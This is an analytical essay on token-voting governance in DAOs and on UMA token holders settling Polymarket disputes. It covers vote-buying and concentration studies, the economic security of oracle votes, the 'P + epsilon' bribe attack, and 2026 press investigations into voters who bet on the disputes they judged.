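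The method prices each voter's tokens as if they had bought them all at the record date, but many voters probably bought long before, for reasons that had nothing to do with the vote. The estimates are therefore closer to the market price of a block of votes than to what anyone actually spent. A high price also doesn't show the buyer's motives, since a raider and a reformer both oppose the status quo.

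### Writing the ballot

These methods matter little if a proposal never reaches a vote, and few members can bring one to a vote. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, 19 accept proposals only from holders with a minimum number of votes, and 13 only from a chosen group. In those 13, a majority of the holders could agree on a change but be unable to propose it. At MakerDAO anyone may submit a proposal, but its voting site displays only those from the DAO's official facilitators.

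The author of a proposal also chooses the options and their order, and on Snapshot everyone can see how the author voted. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* measured how these features correlate with vote share across 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023. The option the proposal's author voted for had a vote share 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. The advantage was 27.1 points for options that approved the proposal and 7.7 points for the option listed first.

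Proposal authors have an advantage partly because they vote with their own tokens. Among proposals where both the author and others voted, the advantage was 45.6 points with the author's tokens counted and 29.7 points without them, so about two thirds of it came from other voters. The advantage was smaller where more was at stake, at 27 to 33 points in the largest financial protocols.

The part that came from other voters has at least three possible explanations. These voters may trust the author to know more than they do, or they may follow whoever votes early. The author may also have followed the voters, by writing the proposal after a forum discussion had shown what people wanted. The data can't distinguish these explanations. One test would be to compare ballots that show each vote immediately with ballots that hide votes until the end, as the game project Illuvium does.

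If the first two explanations are even partly right, a large holder can have more influence than their tokens alone would give them. The study compares proposal authors with company managers, whose proposals to shareholders rarely fail. Companies make it clear who their managers are, but in a DAO the author may be a founder, a developer or a large holder, and voters may know them only by an address.

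### Do large holders serve themselves in ordinary times?

Raids are easy to notice, but we can learn little from them about the thousands of votes that nobody disputes. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) tries to measure the everyday harm from concentrated voting power, using a model and data on 570 DAOs.

In the model, a large holder considers a proposal that would benefit them privately but harm the platform. To pass it, they need enough tokens to win the vote, usually half. Buying those tokens is expensive because each purchase pushes the price up. The holder compares the private gain with the cost of buying votes plus their share of the damage, which is proportional to the tokens they hold.

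In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the proposal destroys 100 units of value and gives the large holder a private gain of 60. The cost of buying tokens grows with the square of the share the holder still needs, so a holder who needs another 40 per cent of the tokens pays 64 and one who needs another 10 per cent pays 4.

| Share held at the start | Cost of buying up to half | Own share of the damage | Total cost | Worth doing for a gain of 60? |
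|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 50 | 114 | No |
| 40% | 4 | 50 | 54 | Yes |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| 70% | 0 | 70 | 70 | No |

The most dangerous holder has enough tokens to win votes easily but not enough to bear most of the damage from abusing that control. As a stake grows, it first makes control easier and only later makes abuse unattractive, so a larger stake does not always mean better incentives.

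To test the model, Han, Lee and Li followed the DAOs week by week from July 2020 to September 2024. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the votes cast, and growth with the change in the value of deposited assets. When the index was one standard deviation higher, growth in the following week was 3.9 percentage points lower. The difference in growth shrank as the index rose, and growth was lowest at an index of 0.67. That is roughly the index when one voter casts 82 per cent of the votes and the rest are scattered among many others. In about four fifths of the weekly observations, the three largest voters cast at least half of the votes.

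The 3.9-point figure is too large to be a lasting effect of concentration. If it continued for a year, a DAO would end up with about an eighth of the deposits it would otherwise have had. An early draft, *DAO Governance* (2023), covered 207 DAOs up to July 2022 and found an effect of 1.1 points in the same direction. The difference suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the sample and the method.

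Causation could also run the other way. If small holders lose interest in a platform, they may stop voting before they withdraw their deposits, so the remaining votes will look more concentrated just before growth falls. Han, Lee and Li address this using airdrops, which are free distributions of tokens. Airdrops made votes less concentrated, and their result held when they used only the part of concentration that airdrops predicted. But airdrops also advertise the platform, so they might increase deposits even if nobody's voting power changed.

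The model is about proposals that harm other holders, but the regressions don't identify any such proposals. They show that platforms with concentrated votes grow more slowly, which could result from self-serving decisions, bad decisions made in good faith, or users leaving because they distrust the large holders.

Two other results fit the model. Concentration did less harm on larger platforms, where a large holder has more to lose. Platforms whose tokens were expensive to trade grew faster, by 2.4 points for each standard deviation in trading costs, but only when the top three voters had less than half of the votes. Once they have more than half, they don't need to buy more, so trading costs cannot stop them. DAOs that asked voters to lock up their tokens also grew faster, by 5.6 to 7.2 points a week. Locked tokens can count as deposits, which inflates that figure, but user numbers also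 grew faster, by 3.5 to 5.7 points.

Cong and colleagues studied trading around votes, which is closer to self-dealing. They found unusual buying of tokens before votes, and the people who managed proposals earned 9.5 per cent more than the market. The managers knew what was coming and could buy from holders who did not. In a listed company, such trading could lead to prosecution.

But insiders can trade profitably without capturing the DAO. If a proposal is good for the DAO, the token's price rises, and the proposal's manager can earn a large return without changing any votes, at the expense of people who sold too early. The same data would be evidence of capture only if they showed managers writing proposals in order to trade on them, or profiting from proposals that made the DAO worse off.

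### The work that small holders leave undone

A strong argument in favour of large holders is that somebody has to read the proposals. Suppose a bad proposal would cost a DAO's holders $1 million. A person with 0.001 per cent of the tokens would lose $10, and checking the code might take a day. A person with 5 per cent would lose $50,000 and could afford to hire an expert. If nobody had a large stake, checking proposals might be in no one's interest.

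Small holders behave much as this argument predicts. Voting on the blockchain costs a fee, and Pahari and colleagues cite earlier work showing that small voters pay far more per vote than large ones. At Uniswap, more people vote in the free off-chain polls, but the binding votes attract far more voting power. Large holders and delegates do most of the voting when it costs money and has consequences.

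Large holders can also protect a DAO. Humpy was the only large voter to support the first Compound proposal in May 2024, and the proposal lost by more than seven to one, so the votes that protected the treasury probably came mostly from other large holders and delegates. They may also have cast most of the votes for the veto that Compound adopted in August, which received more than twice as many votes as the raid proposal.

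Economists value large shareholders because they monitor managers. Han, Lee and Li argue that this benefit matters less in DAOs, which have no managers. This is only partly right, because many DAOs pay outside companies to do their work, as Uniswap's does with Uniswap Labs, and somebody has to check whether those companies deserve the money. The case for large holders as monitors fails when the holder and the company are the same people, or close to each other, because the person with the best reason to check is then also the one being paid.

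Madhwal and colleagues found that governance measures explain little of the difference in token returns. This could mean that concentrated control does holders little harm, or that buyers expected the harm from the start. If everyone knows that a few holders control a DAO, its token will be cheaper on the first day, and its later returns will look much like those of any other token.

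## When can a token vote be trusted to settle a disputed fact?

Token holders at Uniswap or Compound vote on what their organisation should do, but holders of the UMA token also vote on what has happened in the world. Their best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event occurs and nothing if it does not. When traders disagree about whether the event occurred, UMA holders vote, and the result determines who gets the money. Most of these rulings are probably right, because most of the questions are easy. The votes are harder to trust when someone with many votes has a lot to gain, or when the question has no clear answer.

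### Why voters might converge on the truth

Suppose several hundred strangers answer the same yes-or-no question without seeing one another's answers, and each earns a reward only for matching the majority. Each person has to guess what the rest will say. The true answer is the natural guess, because everyone can look it up and knows that the others can too. Economists call an obvious shared choice like this a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who have to meet in a city without communicating tend to pick the same landmark.

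Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, writes the game as a table of what one voter earns, where P is the reward.

| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | P | 0 |
| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

If the other voters tell the truth, nobody gains by lying alone. But a false consensus is just as stable, because a voter who expects the false answer to win earns nothing by opposing it. The reward only encourages voters to agree with one another. They agree on the truth because it is the most obvious answer, and if another answer becomes more obvious, the same reward leads them to that one instead. The main condition is that voters do not collude. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* includes it when stating the theory, saying that the most likely consensus among participants who are not colluding is the truth.

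Settling facts by token vote is about as old as blockchain prediction markets. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* traces it to Truthcoin, a 2014 design in which voters decided outcomes and paid penalties for voting wrongly. A rival design from the same year used trusted arbiters instead. Polymarket usually uses neither, since it calls a vote only after a dispute.

### How UMA settles a disputed market

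Every Polymarket market has written rules for deciding its outcome. After the event, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750, according to Polymarket's documentation. The documentation describes this step as open to anyone, but in August 2025 UMA holders approved limiting it to a list of experienced proposers, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

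Other people then have two hours to challenge the proposal. A challenger has to match the bond, according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). If nobody challenges, the answer stands and the market pays out. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that about 1.5 per cent of UMA proposals are challenged. A first challenge only leads to a new proposal, and a second one brings the question to a vote. In December 2026, a market about coins leaving wallets attributed to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor reached this stage after challengers had disputed two "Yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

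Only staked UMA tokens count in the vote. For the first 24 hours, each voter submits a hash, a string of characters computed from the vote and a secret random number. The hash hides the vote but commits the voter to it. During the next 24 hours, voters publish their votes and numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* explains that the secrecy prevents voters from learning how others voted until it is too late to copy them.

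Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins only if it has the backing of 65 per cent of all staked tokens and at least 5 million tokens take part in the vote. If no answer meets these conditions, the vote rolls to another round, and after four rolls the question can be deleted. Abstaining therefore counts against every answer, and a group with more than 35 per cent of the staked tokens can block any ruling by not voting.

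Under the rules at the system's launch in 2023, a staker who voted for the losing answer, or did not vote, forfeited 0.1 per cent of their locked stake, a penalty known as slashing. The winners shared the forfeited stake in proportion to their own stakes. UMA chose the rate so that someone who got every vote wrong would lose about as much as they earned from staking. It does not slash anyone over votes on its own governance, presumably because policy questions have no wrong answer.

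Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 of these votes from before June 2026. In 54 per cent of them, the voters ruled that the proposal had come too early. They ruled Yes in 25 per cent, No in 19 per cent and "unknown" in 2 per cent. These counts don't show how often the voters were right, because the vote is itself the official answer. But checking whether a proposal came too early often means little more than comparing a date with the rules, so in about half of the cases the truth was probably the obvious answer for voters to converge on.

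### How much stake makes cheating unprofitable

A penalty of 0.1 per cent won't deter someone who would make millions from a wrong ruling. Liu and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger condition, economic security, under which any group able to force a wrong ruling would lose at least as much as it gained.

Let π be the most that anyone could gain from the wrong ruling, W the value of the stake that voters have committed to the question, and α the corruption threshold, the smallest share of the votes that lets a group fix the result. The group needs stake worth αW. If it forfeits all of that stake after a wrong ruling, cheating does not pay as long as αW is at least π, which gives the condition

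W ≥ π/α.

At UMA's threshold of 0.65, deterring an attack that could gain $13 million takes $13 million / 0.65 = $20 million of committed stake. With only $15 million committed, a group could rig the result with $9.75 million, lose all of it and still make a profit of $3.25 million.

Stake that is large enough to protect one ruling may be too small when the same tokens back several at once. Suppose $20 million of stake backs two markets, and corrupting either would yield $13 million. A group with 65 per cent of the stake could corrupt both, gaining $26 million and losing $13 million, even though each market passes the test alone. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues assign each voter a share of every market's requirement. If market j needs rⱼ = πⱼ/α, and voter i has committed wᵢⱼ of the market's total stake Wⱼ, then the sum of rⱼ × wᵢⱼ/Wⱼ over all open markets must not exceed the voter's whole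 stake. Added up over all voters, the two markets in the example need $40 million of stake.

UMA's figure is an estimate because the inputs come from different dates. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, an undated live page listing disputes from spring 2026, showed 19.8 million staked tokens, so a ruling needed 12.85 million. CryptoSlate gave a price of $0.40 on 23 June 2026, and Walen (2026), in *UMA (UMA) Price Reaches $0.33*, gave a price of $0.33 on 12 August.

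| Date of price | Price of UMA | Value of 19.8 million staked tokens | Largest gain this could secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2026 | $0.40 | $7.9 million | $5.1 million |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.33 | $6.5 million | $4.2 million |

The worked example's $13 million gain would have far exceeded UMA's limit on either date. The number of staked tokens has also fallen from about 33.4 million in September 2025, based on data in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. If that many had still been staked, the August figure would have been about $7.2 million.

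The 65 per cent threshold amounts to 12.85 million tokens, only about 14 per cent of the 90.7 million in circulation. An older version of UMA's documentation rested security on the cost of buying 51 per cent of all tokens, a much higher bar than existing stakers face. An outsider's bar is closer to that. If no current stakers cooperated, a newcomer would have to stake about 36.8 million tokens to reach 65 per cent of the enlarged total, and buying two fifths of the circulating supply would push the price up steeply. An attack is therefore cheapest for people who already hold a large stake.

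Liu and colleagues checked how often the condition was met in 3,029 Polymarket markets that challengers disputed before June 2026. They used each market's open interest, the total value of live positions, as the possible gain, and compared the resulting requirement with the total UMA voters had staked at the time. The requirement exceeded that total in 24 markets, while the other 99 per cent met the condition.

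That 99 per cent is less reassuring than it looks because an attacker would choose a target from the largest markets, where the 24 failures are. The test also took the markets one at a time, although 324 of the 401 voting rounds that Liu and colleagues examined separately had more than one market. However, open interest probably overstates the gain, since an attacker would have to own every share on the wrong side to collect all of it. The biggest problem is that the condition assumes the cheats lose their whole stake, which they don't under UMA's rules.

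### What happens when the wrong side wins

UMA penalises whoever loses the vote. If a dishonest group gets 65 per cent, it sets the official answer, keeps its stake, and collects the stake forfeited by honest voters. Buterin's *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) describes the same weakness in blockchains generally, which can resist attackers up to a certain size but impose no penalty on one large enough to succeed.

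The remaining deterrent is the fear that a corrupt ruling would ruin the token's price. Suppose a group held 12.85 million tokens, worth $5.1 million at the June price, and stood to make $1 million from a false ruling. It would lose money overall only if the price fell by more than about a fifth. A scandal could cause such a fall, but a single doubtful ruling among thousands might not, and the fall would hurt honest holders just as much.

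### Outside bets and early voices

Some voters also hold shares in the market they are judging, Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Suppose a voter has 100,000 staked tokens, worth $40,000 in June, and 10,000 shares that pay $1 each if the ruling is Yes. If the voter votes Yes and the ruling is No, they lose 100 tokens, or $40. Even without colluding with anyone, the voter can expect to profit from a false Yes vote if it raises the chance of a Yes ruling by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

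The secret ballot only partly stops voters from copying one another, because they can still share their opinions. UMA's voters discuss disputes in open chat channels before they vote, and the Polymarket Guide warns that some users repeat the same points to influence others. Because the system rewards voters for matching the majority, a large holder who announces a view early helps others predict which answer will win, whether or not that view is correct. On Betmoar's page, 17 of the 332 voters held 93.8 per cent of the tokens committed so far, so a small voter has good reason to follow one of them.

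Some evidence from AI models suggests that discussion before a vote makes group judgements worse. Kota had three language models answer 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. When the models answered independently and a confidence-weighted vote combined their answers, they were right 83.4 per cent of the time. When they debated first, they were right about 76 per cent of the time, less often than any of the three alone. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers. Language models with no money at stake are only a rough stand-in for token holders, though token holders have an additional reason to follow a confident voice. Even without debate, the combined vote beat the best single model by only one percentage point, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

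### A bribe that costs nothing

Andrew Miller, a computer scientist, found a way to break the voting game without owning any votes, and Buterin described it. The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes for the false answer a little more than the normal reward, but only if the false answer loses. With a reward of $10 and a promised bribe of $11, a voter's earnings become:

| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
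|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote for the false answer | $0 | $10 |

Voting for the false answer now pays more in both rows. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail should vote for the false answer, because the attacker covers the loss. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins, the condition for paying the bribe is never met, and the attacker pays nothing. Buterin calls this the "P + epsilon" attack, epsilon being the small extra amount. The attacker must convince voters that the money is there, for instance by locking it in a smart contract. Such a contract would be easy to write for UMA, which publishes its votes, because the program could check how each person voted.

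At UMA's launch penalty, a briber would need to lock up only a small sum. A staker who votes against the majority loses 0.1 per cent of the stake and misses out on a share of the forfeits, worth at most another 0.05 per cent or so. If the attack fails because the true answer gets its 65 per cent, at most 35 per cent of the staked tokens, or 6.9 million, can earn the bribe. Covering their losses of about 0.15 per cent would take 10,700 tokens, or $4,300 at the June price. This leaves out voters' expected losses from a fall in the token's price, but a small voter bears very little of that and can hardly affect it.

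Spreading votes more widely does not solve the problem. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that in blockchain mining, bribing a majority gets cheaper when many small participants share the mining power. The few holders who dominate UMA's votes would be harder to bribe in this way, but they would also find it much easier to agree on a false answer among themselves.

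Buterin considered several repairs. One is to let the next round of voting decide who earned the reward in this one, so that an attacker has to corrupt every later round as well. But an attacker who really pays for one round far in the future gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate. Another is for honest voters to split their votes, say 60 to 40, and collect both the reward and the bribe. This fails because each voter does better individually by switching entirely to the false answer. The simplest repair, which also works best, is to make voters post large deposits and take more from the minority the closer the vote is. The attack still works, but the promised bribe has to exceed the deposit.

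Few people appear to have tried the attack, and Buterin concedes that voting on truth may work in practice. Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest that no attacker can be sure of winning. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on voters being honest, which the rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Questions without a true answer

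Everything so far assumes that there is a correct answer for voters to find. Some markets have none, because their rules leave a key word undefined. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million market on an Iran peace deal was stuck in June 2026 over what "permanent" meant. Voters in such a case still need an answer to converge on, and a large holder's opinion may be the most visible one left. The penalty then falls on voters who interpreted the wording differently from the majority.

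Liu and colleagues leave these markets out of their model, since "the stake needed to cheat" has no meaning if nobody can say which ruling would be cheating. They suggest reducing the ambiguity before a market settles, through clearer wording, named sources, cut-off times, rules for edge cases and timely clarifications. The 2 per cent of votes that ended in "unknown" does not show how common ambiguity is, because voters often have to choose Yes or No on ambiguous questions too.

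### Adding a second review

For questions that do have an answer, Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote and adding a trusted reviewer to hear appeals. Voters commit stake to a particular market, and the vote goes ahead only if the commitments are large enough. The ruling takes effect at once, so traders get their money, but the stake behind it stays locked for a period (48 hours in the simulation). During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal. If the reviewer finds that the ruling was wrong, it still stands, but the people who voted for it lose their stake and the traders they harmed receive compensation.

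This closes the gap in UMA's rules, because a dishonest majority would lose its stake even if it won the vote. The forfeited stake should also cover the damage, since the condition requires it to be worth at least π. But that only holds if the stake keeps its value. UMA's voters stake UMA tokens, and a notorious ruling could cut the tokens' price just when the reviewer takes them away, which would shrink both the penalty and the compensation.

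Voters also need to earn enough to make checking the facts worth their time. In the proposal, each market has a fixed pool of money that voters share in proportion to their committed stake. If a market needs $2 million of stake and one voter supplies $500,000, that voter gets a quarter of the pool. The pool then has to be at least $16 to cover a checking cost of $4. The simulation used average checking costs of $0.20 for a person helped by AI, and $1 and $4 for about 5 and 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour.

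| Average cost of checking, per voter | Pool that is enough for 99% of markets, taken singly | Total that is enough for 99% of voting rounds, with markets grouped |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $20 | $200 |
| $1 | $120 | $1,002 |
| $4 | $480 | $4,009 |

On its own, almost every market would cost less than the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits. The amounts for grouped markets are higher than strictly necessary because they come from a more cautious method.

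These costs are low partly because a few large holders are cheaper to recruit than many small ones. Each voter has to check the facts once, whatever their stake, and Liu and colleagues note that one or a few large voters are often enough. This saves money, but a ruling could then rest on the judgement of one or two people, without the independent guesses that the convergence theory depends on. The simulation leaves out the reviewer's pay and what voters lose by having their tokens locked.

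The security proof assumes that someone appeals every corrupt ruling and that the reviewer always gets it right. Voting still saves work, because a reviewer would see only the appeals, and over half of the disputes are about proposals that came too early. But the guarantee against cheating comes from the reviewer, and if token holders appoint the reviewer, the large holders whom the reviewer is meant to check could choose someone friendly. Liu and colleagues would skip the vote and send the question straight to the reviewer when a market is too big for all of the available stake to secure, as 24 of the 3,029 were.

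## What happened when token holders judged Polymarket disputes?

On its website, Polymarket calls UMA token holders "an impartial arbiter" of disputed bets. In May 2026, reporters at Barron's, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg checked that description against public records of votes and bets. Between them, they found that a few wallets cast most of the votes, that many voters also bet on Polymarket, and that some had bet on the disputes they were judging. It is harder to tell whether those bets changed any rulings.

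Polymarket had legal reasons to leave disputes to outsiders. In 2022 it settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator that had accused it of breaking trading rules, and began using UMA. According to *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026), handing the rulings to a scattered group of token holders helped Polymarket argue that it was an offshore platform beyond American reach. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how bets resolve. Kalshi, its regulated rival, makes the final ruling on all of its own markets.

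The number of disputes has grown quickly. UMA holders voted on 354 Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reports that traders had disputed more than 1,150 bets in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025.

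### The Ukraine minerals ruling

In March 2025, Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree by the end of the month to give the United States access to its rare earth minerals. They had traded about $7 million on the question, according to Jakobson's *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*. UMA's voters ruled Yes before the month was over, although the two governments were still negotiating and did not sign a deal until 30 April.

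CoinDesk, a crypto news outlet, described the ruling as a governance attack by the owner of the wallet BornTooLate.eth. According to Coinlive's summary of the report, the wallet voted Yes and was among the five largest stakers, with about 1.3 million UMA tokens. Another widely circulated claim was that one holder cast about 5 million tokens, or 25 per cent of the votes. If both figures are right, voters cast about 20 million tokens in total and BornTooLate.eth accounted for about 6.5 per cent of them, so the holder must have used other wallets too.

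Even if the large holder cast 25 per cent of the votes, other holders must have supplied at least 40 more percentage points to reach UMA's 65 per cent threshold. They either agreed with the large holder or expected Yes to win and didn't want to be on the losing side.

The sums involved aren't clear evidence of an attack. The largest winner in the market made just over $55,000, and the largest loser lost about $73,000. BornTooLate.eth's owner had spent over $2 million on UMA over more than a year. If that owner was also the largest winner, a fall of about 3 per cent in the value of the tokens would have cancelled the profit. Nobody would spend $2 million just to win this bet, but someone who already owns the tokens risks only a fall in their price. They could also spread a bet over several accounts, so the largest single win may understate the gain.

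Some reports said the largest winners did not vote. That would fit a less dramatic explanation, in which the large holders who vote in most disputes guessed which answer would win and voted for it. Several people told DL News that UMA's penalties lead token holders to do this, and its reporters saw a chat in which one holder admitted voting against their own belief.

The voters got the answer wrong, although anyone could have checked it, and they also had the option of ruling that the proposal came too early. UMA's supporters said the system had worked, and it did in the sense that the votes met the threshold and nobody broke a rule. Calling the ruling capture would require evidence that the people who pushed for Yes stood to gain from it, such as Yes shares in their own accounts.

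### When Polymarket disagrees with the voters

Polymarket said on Discord that the Ukraine market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It had evidently told voters how it understood the question, and they had ruled the other way. It still gave no refunds, because it did not consider the ruling a "market failure".

Polymarket had been more generous in 2024, when it refunded traders after a dispute over whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in launching a crypto token. The voters decided overwhelmingly that the evidence did not suggest he was. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the question was ambiguous and that voters had chosen "the least bad answer". Polymarket said it firmly believed that UMA had got the answer wrong. Polymarket therefore decides whether the losers of a disputed ruling get their money back, even though it is not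 supposed to judge disputes.

In two prominent disputes in 2026, the voters ruled as Polymarket wanted. In one, traders had bet about $12 million on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping, China's president, in March. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the war in Iran, he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one.

On the evening of 29 March, a UMA voter with roughly 10 per cent of the votes announced on Discord that they were voting Yes. Devor found no fresh news that evening, but the market's odds of Yes rose as high as 96.5 per cent. Polymarket then posted that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds reversed, and the market resolved No.

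No was a defensible answer, but the voters seem to have reached it by following first a large holder and then Polymarket. The case also shows how a large voter could profit without changing a ruling. Someone who bought 10,000 Yes shares at 50 cents, announced a Yes vote and sold at 96.5 cents would make $4,650 even if the final answer were No. Devor does not report that the large holder in this case traded.

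### The Strategy bitcoin sale

Polymarket's influence was more obvious in a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. Traders had bet more than $60 million on the question, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Two proposals to resolve the market as No had each been challenged, which sent the question to UMA's voters.

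The question was whether Strategy's sale of bitcoin in May counted if the public learned of it in June. Nobody seriously disputed that the sale happened, and sister markets on Polymarket with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December both resolved Yes without a challenge. On 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the market's page that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. Two days later, 98.6 per cent of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

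Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reported that some voters defended the No ruling on Discord because the announcement had missed the deadline. Markets need a cut-off for evidence, since otherwise a disclosure months later could reopen a settled bet. But Strategy's filing came one day after the deadline, while the result was still open, and the question was whether the company would sell. On that wording, the traders who bet on Yes have the better case.

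One of them, willo2, who said they had lost $500,000, argued that even voters who found the ruling ridiculous had to approve it, because Polymarket had written the answer into the rules. If so, the 98.6 per cent is weak evidence of how many voters thought No was right. A note from Polymarket gives all the voters the same answer to converge on, so although the token vote was still the official decision, Polymarket had in effect made it.

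On 3 July, two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief in a New York state court. They claim that Polymarket broke its contract by changing the terms after the event and that its promise of rules-based results was misleading, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want the $1 each Yes share would have paid and, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), triple damages and an injunction. News outlets had reported no judgment by early December 2026.

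The traders blame Polymarket's note for the result, not the token holders. If the court agrees, Polymarket will find it harder to deny responsibility for disputes on the grounds that someone else decides them.

### Disputes over a single word

Other disputes had no clear answer because they depended on the meaning of a word. In 2025, traders bet about $237 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, and others said it wasn't one because he wore no tie and the outfit wasn't a matching set. Challengers disputed both a Yes and a No proposal, and UMA voters settled on No. Traders on the losing side complained of centralised control, and Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

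Platforms that settle their own disputes can also run into trouble with ambiguous wording. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at a show where she appeared on stage but did not audibly sing, hold a microphone or play an instrument. Polymarket decided that she had performed and paid the Yes side. Kalshi's rules said that dancing or appearing on stage did not count. Kalshi froze trading and paid everyone at the last traded price, under a rule that lets it settle ambiguous cases at its own discretion. Token voting did not cause the ambiguity, but it let people who may have bet on the outcome interpret the wording.

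Sometimes Polymarket has a stake in the dispute. In late 2025, traders bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch its American site before the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The company had opened the site to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed over whether that counted as a launch. The question went to UMA's voters in December. An outside judge was especially useful in this case because any clarification from Polymarket would have been a ruling on its own conduct.

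The largest of these disputes was over the word "permanent" in the $345 million Iran peace market, after the two governments announced only an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The dispute was still open when Dina reported on it on 15 June 2026, so we can learn from it how such disputes arise but not how the voters resolve them. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported that a smaller market on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, with more than $170 million in bets, had ended in a dispute in April.

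### Three investigations

The three newsrooms that examined UMA's voters in May 2026 used different records and asked different questions.

| Newsroom | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Barron's, 12 May | A random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled in a recent four-month period | In 36 markets, some voters had live bets on the result, and every such vote matched the bet |
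| Wall Street Journal, 17 May | Polymarket and blockchain records for the past year | At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts; nearly one dispute in five had a voter with money on it; in most disputes, ten wallets held over half of the votes |
| Bloomberg, late May | Three years of votes from more than 6,400 addresses | Nine wallets cast about half of all the tokens voted |

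Devor wrote the Barron's report. Osipovich and Kessler wrote the Journal's report, and Chepkova summarises its figures. The Bloomberg figures appear in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* and BlockBeats' *Polymarket Dispute Resolution Dominated by Whale Minority* (2026). Dow Jones, which publishes both Barron's and the Journal, has a data-sharing partnership with Polymarket, but Devor used only public data.

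Of the three, the Barron's result looks the most damaging, but honest voters could have produced it too. Someone who thinks the answer is No will buy No shares and vote No, and someone who changes their mind can sell before voting. One test is to look at people who bought shares before the important evidence arrived. If they voted for the side they had bet on more often than voters without bets did in the same disputes, the bets were probably influencing their votes.

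Bloomberg's reporters concluded that the nine wallets had "effectively gained control over who wins and loses" in the most contested bets, according to an extract on FeedBagel. The vote totals don't establish that. Wallets with half of the votes cannot reach 65 per cent without help, though they could block any ruling if they acted together. The half is also a three-year total, so their share of some votes may have been much smaller. BlockBeats adds that they were on the winning side in almost all disputes, but this could be because they controlled the results, because smaller voters copied them, or because most of the questions were easy.

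A wallet may also vote for many people. UMA.rocks, a startup that lets holders pool their tokens and leave the voting to a small committee, cast around 8 per cent of the votes in recent disputes, according to ReadOn. One committee member, known as Scout, lost his place on it after allegations of market manipulation. He denied wrongdoing but admitted that he regularly bet on disputes he was voting on.

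Scout argued that voters with no bets spend five minutes at most on research, while those with money at stake are motivated to find the correct answer. He is probably right about the five minutes, since UMA pays so little for each vote. But a bet rewards careful research only until the trader places it. After that, the trader earns more if one particular answer wins, whether or not it is right. Traders could post their evidence for others to read and leave the voting to people without bets.

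### Why 72 per cent and one in five can both be right

Barron's found an interested voter in 72 per cent of its sample, while the Journal found one in nearly 20 per cent of disputes. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because with a random sample of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 72 per cent runs from about 58 to 83 per cent.

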